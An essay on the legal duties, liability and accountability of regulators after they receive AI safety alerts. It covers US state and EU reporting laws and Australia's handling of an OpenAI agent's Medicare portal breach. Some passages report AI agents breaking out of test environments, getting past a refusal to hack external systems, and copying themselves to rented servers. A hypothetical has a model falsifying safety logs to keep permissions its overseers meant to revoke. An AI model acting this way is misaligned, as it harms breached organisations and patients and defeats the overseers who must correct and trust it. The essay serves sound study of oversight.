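# What a Regulator Owes After Receiving an AI Safety Alert: Duty, Liability and Accountability

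## Alerts, agencies and four kinds of responsibility

An AI safety alert is a message telling a public authority that an artificial intelligence system has caused or may cause harm. Developers send some alerts because the law requires it, while employees, members of the public and outside experts send others because they are worried. Once an alert arrives, the authority can no longer say that it did not know. Its responsibilities from then on are less settled than one might expect, partly because the new American state laws on the subject set detailed requirements for what companies must send but very few for what officials must do afterwards.

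The issue became a practical one in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) said both developers told the European Commission before they told the public. The Australian government, by contrast, learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, in June. It found out after the company had written to a general public inbox.

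### Who sends alerts

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the companies that build the largest models. An alert that such a company sends to an authority under a law or code of practice is an incident report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations is a "frontier developer" and must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state. Three involve harm that has already happened: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the act sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's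 controls, can occur before any harm. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Many warnings fall outside that list. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) points out that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet it, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU about that breach, but Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether the company had to. The best-known alerts of 2026 may therefore not have been incident reports.

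Employees may know of a danger that their employer has decided not to disclose. California protects staff whose job is to assess or manage these risks if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger is real and report it to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. The law does not list the office that receives developers' reports, though the state's general whistleblower law may fill the gap. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* does include the receiving agency. Where the agency is left out, a company's report and an employee's warning about the same model can go to different offices, leaving neither with the full picture. The European Commission has opened a confidential Whistleblower Tool for tech workers and a Compliance Tool for ordinary users, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Members of the public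 can also write to California through the portal that developers use.

Expert panels are a rarer source of alerts. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025) describes the EU's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who advise the Commission and watch for emerging risks in general-purpose models. In October 2026, on the panel's advice, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. An authority would find it awkward to dismiss a warning from people it had picked for their expertise.

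Finally, a cloud provider, security firm or research group could run software that automatically looks for signs of a rogue agent and forwards whatever it finds, without anyone checking whether each finding deserves an official's attention. The three state laws provide for reports from developers and from the public but have no separate channel for automatic ones, so whoever ran the monitor would presumably count as a member of the public. GovAI credits outsiders (independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators) as well as the AI firms themselves with bringing recent incidents to light.

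### Who receives them

In the European Union the main recipient is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It has around 125 staff (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*), which one of the lawmakers who negotiated the AI Act considers far too few. National market surveillance authorities, which police products, deal with other AI systems. However, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those inside regulated products.

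No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout, so the clear reporting duties are in state law. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through a confidential portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. New York's reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Illinois's will go to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, which DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as the administering authority. The New York and Illinois regimes both start on 1 January 2027.

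Australia does not yet have a dedicated recipient for AI safety alerts. Its government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can enforce penalties, and intends to introduce the legislation to Parliament in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

These bodies have different powers to act on the reports they receive. The AI Office can demand that a company fix its model. Under the California act, Cal OES can review a report, pass it to other authorities and publish yearly totals, but the act gives it no power to order a model switched off.

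### What "responsible" can mean

People who say an agency was responsible for acting on a warning may mean any of four things, and arguments about ignored alerts tend to shift from one meaning to another.

They may mean a duty to process the alert by opening, logging and assessing it and sorting it by urgency (triage). Lawyers distinguish here between a mandatory duty, which officials must carry out, and discretion, their lawful freedom to choose whether and how to act. The difference is often a single verb. Cal OES "shall review" incident reports from developers and "may review" those from the public, and the same verbs appear in Illinois and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). An agency can process every alert correctly without taking any further action.

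A duty to act is more demanding, because it means investigating, warning people or making the developer change something. Whether such a duty exists in law depends on whether a court will enforce it. The usual route is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. The judge can order officials to perform a mandatory duty, but if they have discretion, the judge can normally require only that they consider the question properly, and they may still decide to do nothing.

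The Commission's response to the summer's hacks gives some idea of how long officials can take. It knew about them by the end of July and asked the two companies for information in October. In early December it was still assessing their answers and might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. This pace may reflect ordinary diligence, or it may be slow for a case about software that hacks people. A court would consider only whether the law had set the Commission a time limit.

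Liability to pay damages concerns people who have already been harmed. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, they would usually sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the authority owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care to protect them in particular), that it breached that duty by being careless, that the breach caused the harm, and that they suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. Duty and causation are usually hard to prove against a regulator, because somebody else's AI system did the harm and the claimant has to show that the agency would have prevented it by acting sooner. Japan and the countries of continental Europe have their own rules on state liability, but a claimant there also needs unlawful conduct, a causal link and a loss.

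Even a claimant who can prove all of this may be blocked by immunity, a rule that bars damages claims against an authority however careless it was. Legislatures commonly keep some immunity for decisions that involve weighing priorities, and deciding which alerts to pursue first looks very much like such a decision. The New York and Illinois acts also give individuals no new right to sue over a breach (a "private right of action"), so a victim would have to rely on the general law. The EU has shelved rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable, so victims who cannot recover damages from the company may still have a practical reason to sue the regulator.

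Political accountability requires no legal duty. Ministers and agency heads answer to legislatures, inquiries, newspapers and eventually voters, who can punish them for lawful conduct. Considerable political pressure drove the Australian government's response to the Medicare breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that his government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the Home Affairs department told agencies to check their systems by March 2027 for weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

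Blame depends on people finding out, though. Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois are exempt from public-records requests, and the public instead gets anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report. An agency that failed to act on a warning might escape blame for a long time because the public didn't know it had received one.

### One alert, several answers

Suppose a hospital chain uses an AI model to manage its drug orders. The developer discovers that the model has been falsifying the logs the safety team reads, to keep permissions the team wanted to revoke. Nobody has been harmed. The developer judges this a critical safety incident and reports it to a state agency operating under a law like California's. An analyst reads the report the next morning, rates it credible but not urgent, and files it. Five weeks later the same model does the same thing at a second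 hospital chain, the doses are wrong, and eleven patients die.

The agency has met its duty to process the report, because the law required a review and the analyst did one. A court would probably not have ordered it to do more, because passing the report on was discretionary, and the second hospital chain could hardly have asked for an order without knowing that the report existed. The families' claim for damages also looks weak. They would have to show that the agency owed a duty to these patients and not just to the public, and then overcome any immunity for decisions about priorities. But the legislature holds a hearing, a committee member reads out the date the analyst filed the report, and the director leaves office within a week.

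Small changes to the facts would change the answers. If the analyst had never opened the report, the agency would have broken a mandatory duty, and a judge could have ordered it to read the report. The families might still lose their damages claim, because they would need to prove that reading the report would have led to a warning and that the warning would have saved the patients. If the second hospital chain had called to ask about the model and the analyst had said it was safe, the claim would be much stronger in many legal systems, because the hospital would have relied on an assurance the agency gave it directly. If a nurse had sent the alert instead of the developer, the agency could lawfully have left it unread, but the hearing would have been no easier.

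### Two open questions

The example leaves open whether an authority that has received an alert owes anybody something that it did not owe the day before. The law could treat knowledge as turning a general power to protect the public into an obligation towards particular people, or it could leave officials free to weigh the alert as they see fit. The answer may well differ between a court asked for an order, a court asked for damages and a legislature trying to establish who was at fault.

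The prospect of being held responsible may also change how officials behave. If every alert on file is possible evidence against the agency, its staff have a reason to want fewer alerts, or to ask for summaries instead of raw data, meaning unfiltered logs, monitor output and individual reports. The state reporting forms already require only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Fear of blame may not be the explanation, since legislators also had to protect trade secrets and avoid overwhelming small offices. Still, an agency with one paragraph on file has much less to overlook than an agency with the logs, and officials presumably know this. Evidence from older fields of regulation can help settle whether they actually prefer to know less.

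## When an alert counts as received

Nearly everything an agency might owe after an alert depends on its having received the alert, and it is hard to say when that happens. A message can sit on a server for a day before anyone opens it. The person who opens it may not understand it, and the people with the power to act may not hear about it for another week. A lawyer, a minister or a journalist could treat any of these moments as the time of receipt, and the choice often determines how bad the agency looks.

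The best-documented AI case is the email that OpenAI sent to Services Australia about an OpenAI agent's break-in at the Medicare statistics portal. Services Australia, which runs Medicare and the country's welfare payments, owned the portal. It was not an AI regulator, had not been assigned to receive alerts about AI models, and had no power to make OpenAI change one. But the email still had to pass from a shared inbox to a technical team, then to managers, a specialist agency and a minister, and an alert to a regulator would have to go through much the same steps. Outsiders can also trace how the email was handled almost hour by hour, because the government tabled nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November 2026, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

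### Nine days in September

Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, built a timeline from those papers. The break-in happened between about 4am and 5am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. It was still 18 June in California, which probably explains why reports give both dates. OpenAI's security team had written the incident up internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September, mid-morning on Wednesday in San Francisco, at an address the agency uses for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

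OpenAI wrote in a short email that one of its models had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had used this to read parts of internal files, list others and create a small test file. OpenAI had found no sign that the model had reached patient records, and it offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence.

Nobody at the agency noticed the email that day. At 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived, the cybersecurity team found it in a "daily sweep" of the inbox and began triage. A sweep every 24 hours would have found it by early Friday morning, so presumably Thursday's sweep either missed it or didn't happen.

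After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, staff began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, alerted other technology executives. Analysts in the agency's round-the-clock security operations centre joined the work that night. On Tuesday, with help from penetration testers (specialists who break into systems to find their weaknesses), the team confirmed the vulnerability. It escalated the incident but rated the impact "low". The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, learned of the vulnerability at 5.26pm. Services Australia took the portal offline at 6pm, more than five and a half days after OpenAI had described the vulnerability to it.

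Services Australia took five days from the email's arrival, or four from when somebody read it, to investigate and tell ASD. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports four days, while Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports five.

The news took another four days to reach the top of government. McDonald briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, on Thursday 17 September, and she asked for an urgent meeting. On Friday her staff noticed that OpenAI was publishing reports of other incidents, and began to worry that the company would announce this one before the government was ready. McDonald told her office he would try to persuade OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. Gallagher's team did not tell the offices of the prime minister, the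 deputy prime minister and several other ministers until Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. The National Cyber Security Coordinator also learned of the breach that day.

The Australian AI Safety Institute did too, though it nearly had to wait longer. On Saturday afternoon an adviser in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether he had involved the institute. He replied that he had not, because his team had been busy verifying and fixing the problem as a cyber incident, but that he was happy to get to it the following week. The adviser suggested sending the institute something on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This reason was about the record, and the adviser did not mention that the institute might also have had something useful to contribute about a model that breaks into government servers.

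McDonald's priorities made sense for a security chief, and OpenAI's wording had encouraged them. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the company described the matter as "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity" and recommended that the team running the service investigate. A security analyst reading that will ask whether the vulnerability exists and what data it could expose. The data was mostly aggregate health statistics, so "low" was a defensible assessment.

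OpenAI's email contained two alerts. The first was a warning to Services Australia about a weak server. The second was that a developer's model had met a refusal, worked round it and broken into a foreign government's system, and that the developer hadn't noticed for almost two months. The sensitivity of the statistics has little bearing on how worrying the model's behaviour was. Services Australia had the first alert by Friday afternoon, but the second didn't reach anyone whose job was to understand it until the following weekend. On 18 September, less than two months before the prime minister announced a new regulator, officials wrote in a submission to the minister that the breach had no regulatory implications. They may have meant only that no existing rule covered it.

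The papers also suggest several dates for the government's first contact with OpenAI, mainly because they refer to different officials. ASD contacted the company's Australian team on Wednesday 16 September to ask what the model had been doing. By Thursday it had helped arrange a call with the security team in San Francisco for the following Tuesday. McDonald wrote on Friday that he would contact OpenAI that day, and Information Age records the first conversations between Services Australia and the company on Saturday. OpenAI had offered its evidence on 10 September, so the government took six days to answer, and Services Australia, which had received the email, seems to have taken nine. There may have been some earlier contact that the timeline leaves out, since McDonald referred on Friday to the "next stage" of the discussion. Officials apparently spent the days until Tuesday 15 September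 confirming the hole without asking OpenAI for its evidence.

### Who took the blame

Albanese, the prime minister, mostly blamed OpenAI. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he complained about the delay and also called the way the company gave notice unacceptable. The second complaint has some merit. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, when the company's security team had known about the breach for some weeks. Since OpenAI could get a meeting with the deputy prime minister, it did not need to rely on an address meant for members of the public.

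On the other hand, the government had set up the address to receive warnings about holes in its systems, and OpenAI used it for that purpose. Gallagher accepted that the agency could have managed the inbox better. According to Tom's Hardware, she said that staff looked at it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Hoaxes are a real problem for any channel open to the public, and they explain why staff would want to verify a message before alerting a minister, but not why nobody opened this one on Thursday. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also promised that investigators would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach in June.

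OpenAI at first attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", but later gave up that defence. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its response, including its failure to share preliminary findings sooner. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

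Services Australia also chose to check the facts before passing them on. OpenAI spent at least 29 days checking before it told the agency, and the agency spent four days checking again before it told ASD. The difference in delay matters a good deal, as does the fact that only OpenAI's model had broken into anything. But ASD could have started work on Friday with an unverified email, and the agency would have lost very little if the email had turned out to be a hoax.

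### What the rapid review changed

The government published the terms of reference for its rapid review on 24 September, as the breach became public. Under its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) was to examine what AI companies must report and whether existing offences and penalties deter such incidents. On the government's side, it was to examine the pathways for reports, the roles of agencies, and how they share information and escalate an incident. Services Australia was one of the bodies that worked on the review, so it helped assess its own performance.

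The 18 recommendations published on 10 November deal largely with the senders of alerts. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of them. Under Recommendation 3, the government would consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. Under Recommendation 4, it would explore protections for companies that come forward, modelled on existing "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information a company gives them about a cyber incident. Recommendation 8 concerns possible criminal penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent a model from doing harm.

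The main recommendation for the government's own handling of notices is to clarify what agencies should do when they learn of a vulnerability or an incident, including when to escalate it. HeadTopics ties this to the four days that Services Australia took to tell ASD. Other recommendations include better incident procedures, more AI literacy among officials, and fewer old systems connected to the internet. Albanese also said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would prescribe a proper way for companies to notify the government, so they should no longer have to decide where to send a notice.

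EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty, so they do not yet oblige anyone to open an emailed alert. The government has not published the review's findings, so the public does not know how the reviewers judged the missed sweep, the quiet weekend or the "low" rating. IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes an earlier report in which the Australian National Audit Office judged the design of Services Australia's procedures for investigating and responding to cyber incidents only "partly effective".

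### The infant formula report

Services Australia was not a regulator, but regulators lose warnings too. In October 2021 a former employee of Abbott, one of the largest American makers of infant formula, sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a long document alleging safety failures at the company's factory in Sturgis, Michigan, including falsified records and the release of untested formula. The FDA regulated Abbott, had the power to inspect the factory and employed people to handle such complaints.

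Some of those people received the document in October and interviewed the whistleblower in December. Inspectors entered the factory at the end of January 2022, and in February Abbott recalled formula and stopped production there, which worsened a national shortage. The copies the whistleblower mailed to senior officials never reached them. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, blamed the agency's mailroom when he testified to Congress in May 2022. Frank Yiannas, then the deputy commissioner responsible for food policy, said he did not learn of the report until February.

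A 2024 report by the inspector general of the US health department describes a case even closer to that of the Medicare inbox. An FDA employee had archived an earlier complaint about the same factory, from February 2021, by mistake, and the FDA took more than 15 months to deal with it.

In October 2021, the FDA's complaints staff knew what the whistleblower alleged but its leaders did not, so whether the FDA knew depends on whose knowledge counts. The FDA also had a copy of the February 2021 complaint, but nobody who could use it knew about it. The law has ways to decide such cases, though judges developed most of them for companies, not safety regulators.

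### What an agency knows in law

The time a message arrives is the easiest part to settle. For the purposes of Australian federal law, the Electronic Transactions Act 1999 treats a message as received by default once the recipient can retrieve it at an address the recipient has designated, even if nobody reads it. Most American states have adopted a uniform act with a similar rule, under which an electronic record can be received without anyone being aware of it. The reasoning is that senders can't control when recipients look, and a rule based on reading would reward recipients for not checking their email.

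On that approach, OpenAI's message was received at or just after 2.42am on Thursday, if an inbox for public tip-offs counts as an address designated for such messages. No Australian law attached a consequence to receiving a notice about a misbehaving AI model, so the time of receipt mattered little. An act that gave officials a fixed time to respond would have to define when a notice counts as received.

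Many legal rules depend on what an authority knew, and an alert can arrive before anyone knows about it. An authority has actual knowledge of a fact when somebody there is aware of it. It has constructive knowledge when a court treats it as knowing something it ought to have found out, usually because a reasonable body in its position would have looked. Services Australia had actual knowledge from Friday afternoon that OpenAI was reporting a hole, and from Tuesday that the hole existed. It arguably had constructive knowledge from some time on Thursday, because a reasonable agency that invites security warnings and aims to read them daily would have opened this one that day. Gallagher's admission about the inbox would support that argument.

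A claimant could also argue that Services Australia should have known about the intrusion in June. The agent had left a test file on the server, and the agency had logs it could have checked, since its staff spent part of September going through them. If a competent operator would have spotted the intrusion at the time, a court could use constructive knowledge to treat the agency as having known about it for 12 weeks before OpenAI sent its alert. This would be hard to win, because the portal was a dated standalone system holding non-sensitive statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and agencies aren't expected to watch every such system closely.

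A court also has to decide whose knowledge counts as the agency's, a question called attribution. American law usually starts from the rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that an employee's knowledge counts as the organisation's if it matters to the employee's duties. If a security analyst discovers a hole, the agency therefore counts as knowing about it, even if the analyst tells nobody. If the only employee who knows is a clerk who processes pension claims and heard about the hole from a friend at OpenAI, the agency probably doesn't count as knowing.

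Some rules require an alert to reach someone more senior. In *Gebser v. Lago Vista Independent School District* (1998), a student whose teacher had sexually abused her sought damages from her school district under a federal law against sex discrimination in education. The US Supreme Court held that she had to show that an official with the authority to correct the problem actually knew about it and deliberately failed to respond. Her school's principal had heard complaints about the teacher's suggestive remarks in class, but the Court thought these were not enough to alert him to the abuse. A similar test would have favored the FDA's leaders. It would also make the content of an alert important, because officials who hear about a related but lesser problem may not count as knowing about the serious one.

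The most useful case on choosing between these approaches is *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), which the Privy Council decided on appeal from New Zealand. An investment manager had used his company's money to buy a large stake in a listed firm without telling the board. New Zealand law required a holder to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew, or ought to have known, about it. The company argued that it had not known, because its directors had not. Lord Hoffmann considered the purpose of the disclosure rule and decided that the relevant knowledge was that of the person with authority to buy the shares. He reasoned that a board could otherwise avoid the duty by paying as little attention as possible to its investment managers.

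The same reasoning applies to AI alerts. If a statute requires an agency to review incident reports, the knowledge of the staff who handle them is presumably what counts, since the agency could otherwise escape its duty by never telling the director. If a legislature accuses a minister of hiding a warning, it makes little sense to count anything except what the minister personally knew. The government could therefore count as having received the same email on 10, 11 or 19 September, depending on the duty or accusation at issue.

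Knowledge is harder to attribute to an organization when it is scattered among several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court accepted that a bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, even if no single employee knew all of it. Australian judges have been more cautious. In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), the Full Federal Court refused to combine two bank officers' knowledge to find that the bank had acted unconscionably when neither officer had. At a regulator, one analyst might well read a developer's report while another takes a call from a worried employee. Whether the regulator counts as knowing what the two messages mean together could depend on its country and on whether anyone had the job of comparing them.

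Pooling the knowledge of separate public bodies is an even bigger step, and the bodies often resist it. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry on AI that it had not opened an investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics. By then, the prime minister had described the breach to reporters in New York. The police obviously knew about it in the ordinary sense, but they were waiting for a formal report before treating it as their responsibility.

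### A feed that nobody reads

Suppose a cloud provider's monitor sends an AI regulator 40,000 flags a day, and one of them correctly identifies an agent copying itself to a rented server. Under the usual rules, that flag has arrived, at least if the regulator gave the provider the address it was sent to. But if nobody opens it, no official has actual knowledge of it. The regulator's responsibility then depends on whether it ought to have looked, and courts have said very little about that for automatic feeds.

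A regulator that asked for the feed, or made the provider build it, would have a much weaker excuse for never reading any of it than one that received it unasked from a stranger. It would also matter whether cheap software could have picked out the important flag, and whether somebody had phoned that week to warn of a problem at that provider. If an agency's staff suspected trouble and deliberately left the file closed, their ignorance might not protect the agency at all, because courts in many settings treat such wilful blindness as knowledge.

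New York City's pothole law offers a precedent. Under this 1979 local law, people injured by a broken street or pavement generally cannot sue the city unless it had written notice of the defect and failed to repair it within 15 days. Trial lawyers responded by setting up the Big Apple Pothole and Sidewalk Protection Corporation, which surveyed the pavements and gave the city maps marking defects with symbols. The maps were bulk data, produced largely to make sure that the city knew about the defects, and courts accepted that they could count as written notice. But in *D'Onofrio v. City of New York* (2008), the state's highest court ruled against two injured people because the symbols on the map did not clearly show the defects that had hurt them.

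A court that took the same view of the cloud provider's feed would look closely at what the flag contained. A flag that identified the agent, the server and the copying would be fairly good notice, even among 40,000 others. If the flag recorded only "unusual network activity", it probably would not be, and a victim would have to argue that the regulator should have investigated and found those details.

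## What AI laws require of the authority that gets a report

Officials' duties after receiving an alert depend on the law under which it was sent. Most AI laws require officials to read what developers send but let them decide whether to act on it. Only two provisions, both European, set a deadline for deciding how to respond to a dangerous system. One gives officials seven days for high-risk systems, but it does not yet apply. The other gives them two weeks for general-purpose models, starting only when a panel of outside experts votes to send an alert.

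### Seven days for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act has the strictest wording. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency calls. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report, but only ten if somebody has died and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the authority "shall take appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the notification.

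Those measures are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), a general law on product safety that also covers toys and machinery. If a product presents a serious risk, Article 19 requires the authority to ban its sale, or to have it withdrawn or recalled where nothing else would remove the risk. Under other articles, authorities can take milder steps. They can restrict sales, have a warning shown to people who use the product online, buy a sample and take it apart, or tell the company to correct the fault.

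The authority itself decides whether a risk is serious, using a risk assessment. Under the regulation's definition, which Eurlexa (2024) reproduces, a risk is serious if the likelihood and severity of harm call for rapid intervention by the authority. This is slightly circular, because the authority's duty to intervene depends on its own judgment that it should intervene quickly.

An authority could probably comply by deciding, with reasons, to do nothing, though no court has ruled on this. Article 19 requires a ban or a recall only for a serious risk, so an authority that assesses the system and finds no such risk has nothing more to do under that article. Article 73 supports this reading. It requires national authorities to notify the Commission of every serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it", so legislators evidently expected some reports to end without action.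 A victim's lawyer could reply that "shall take" does not mean "shall consider taking", and that providers only have to report once something has already gone badly wrong. Even on the reading that favours the authority, it must carry out the assessment within seven days, and the text offers no defence if it simply lets that time pass.

Suppose that in 2028 an AI system in Lyon ranks an emergency call about a heart attack as minor and the caller dies. The provider reports the death on a Monday. By the following Monday, the French authority might tell the provider to disable the ranking, or it might find that the system worked properly and the line had dropped, and close the file. Either response would probably meet the authority's legal duty.

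The authority has only seven days to act. Under the product regulation, a company normally gets at least ten working days to comment before an authority orders anything, except in urgent cases. To order a recall within seven days, the authority will therefore have to show that the matter is urgent. The provider may also send an incomplete report first and a full one later. Article 73 counts from receipt of the notification, so the incomplete report presumably starts the seven days, and the authority may have to choose its measures when it knows least. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes, which gives them some help with the evidence.

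The authority's duties to pass on information are clearer. It must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident, and if the incident involved fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

No authority has had to do any of this yet, because the high-risk rules will start in December 2027 at the earliest. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* dates the law that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to 8 July 2026. The same law made the AI Office the supervisor of many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and of AI systems inside very large platforms such as YouTube and LinkedIn. The Commission's summary of Article 73 indicates that providers of those systems will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, in which case the seven-day rule should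 bind the Office too. The Office could then have seven days to respond to an incident involving a company's recruitment software, but no deadline for responding to one involving the model that the software runs on.

### No deadline for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the providers' obligations, which include reporting serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act doesn't require the Office to acknowledge such a report, assess it by any deadline or tell anyone what it concluded.

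The Office has considerable powers, but nearly all of them are worded with "may". Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission "may request" documents and information, and must then set a deadline for the company's answer. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office "may conduct evaluations" of a model if the company's documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives. The Commission can also ask for access to the model's source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" that a company comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern".

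Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes these powers as a sequence that runs from asking questions to taking a model off the market. The Office can pause along the way for a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. This may be a good way to fix a model quickly, but it also means that the Office can lawfully spend months in talks after receiving an incident report.

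The companies have much less freedom than the Office. They "shall supply" the information that the Commission requests, and if they don't, the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act sets no comparable penalty for the Office if it reads a report late.

The Office's small staff is a decent argument for leaving it this much choice, because a deadline for every report could push staff to close trivial files on schedule while a serious case waited. Christoph calls the Office significantly underresourced and cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the Commission added 38 people to the Office as enforcement began. But a deadline for deciding whether to investigate is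 much less demanding than a deadline for finishing an investigation, and the Commission has already accepted a deadline for that decision when alerts come from its own experts.

### Two weeks for the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. *Article 90*, on the European Commission's site, makes the response optional, since the Commission "may exercise the powers" described above to assess the matter.

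The detailed rules are firmer. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office "shall evaluate" a qualified alert and decide whether to use its powers. If it decides not to, it must close the alert within two weeks of receiving the complete alert.

The word "complete" gives the Office some leeway on timing. The Office can ask the panel for more information before deciding, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel answers. The regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask, so a cautious official could keep an alert open for much longer than two weeks without breaking the rule, though the panel would presumably notice.

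The Office also doesn't clearly have to explain a decision to close an alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons if it refuses the panel's request to obtain documents from a developer, or refuses to lend the panel's help to a national authority, but the article on qualified alerts contains no such requirement. EU institutions have a general duty to give reasons for their legal acts, but it is uncertain whether closing an alert would count as one. The public may not learn of the decision either. The panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, subject to exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's strategic interests, but the list of things to publish does not mention qualified alerts by name.

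A simple majority of the panel's members must vote to send one of these alerts, which means 31 people on a panel of 60. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and give a contact at the company. The panel can send one on its own initiative, without waiting for the developer to report anything or for the Commission to ask. A researcher who wanted the AI Office to reach a decision about a rogue agent by a particular date would do best to persuade a majority of the panel, because a report from the agent's developer would not set a deadline for that decision.

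### Employees, customers and everybody else

The AI Office has set itself deadlines for responding to reports from people inside the industry (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the sender within 14 working days whether the case falls within its powers. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

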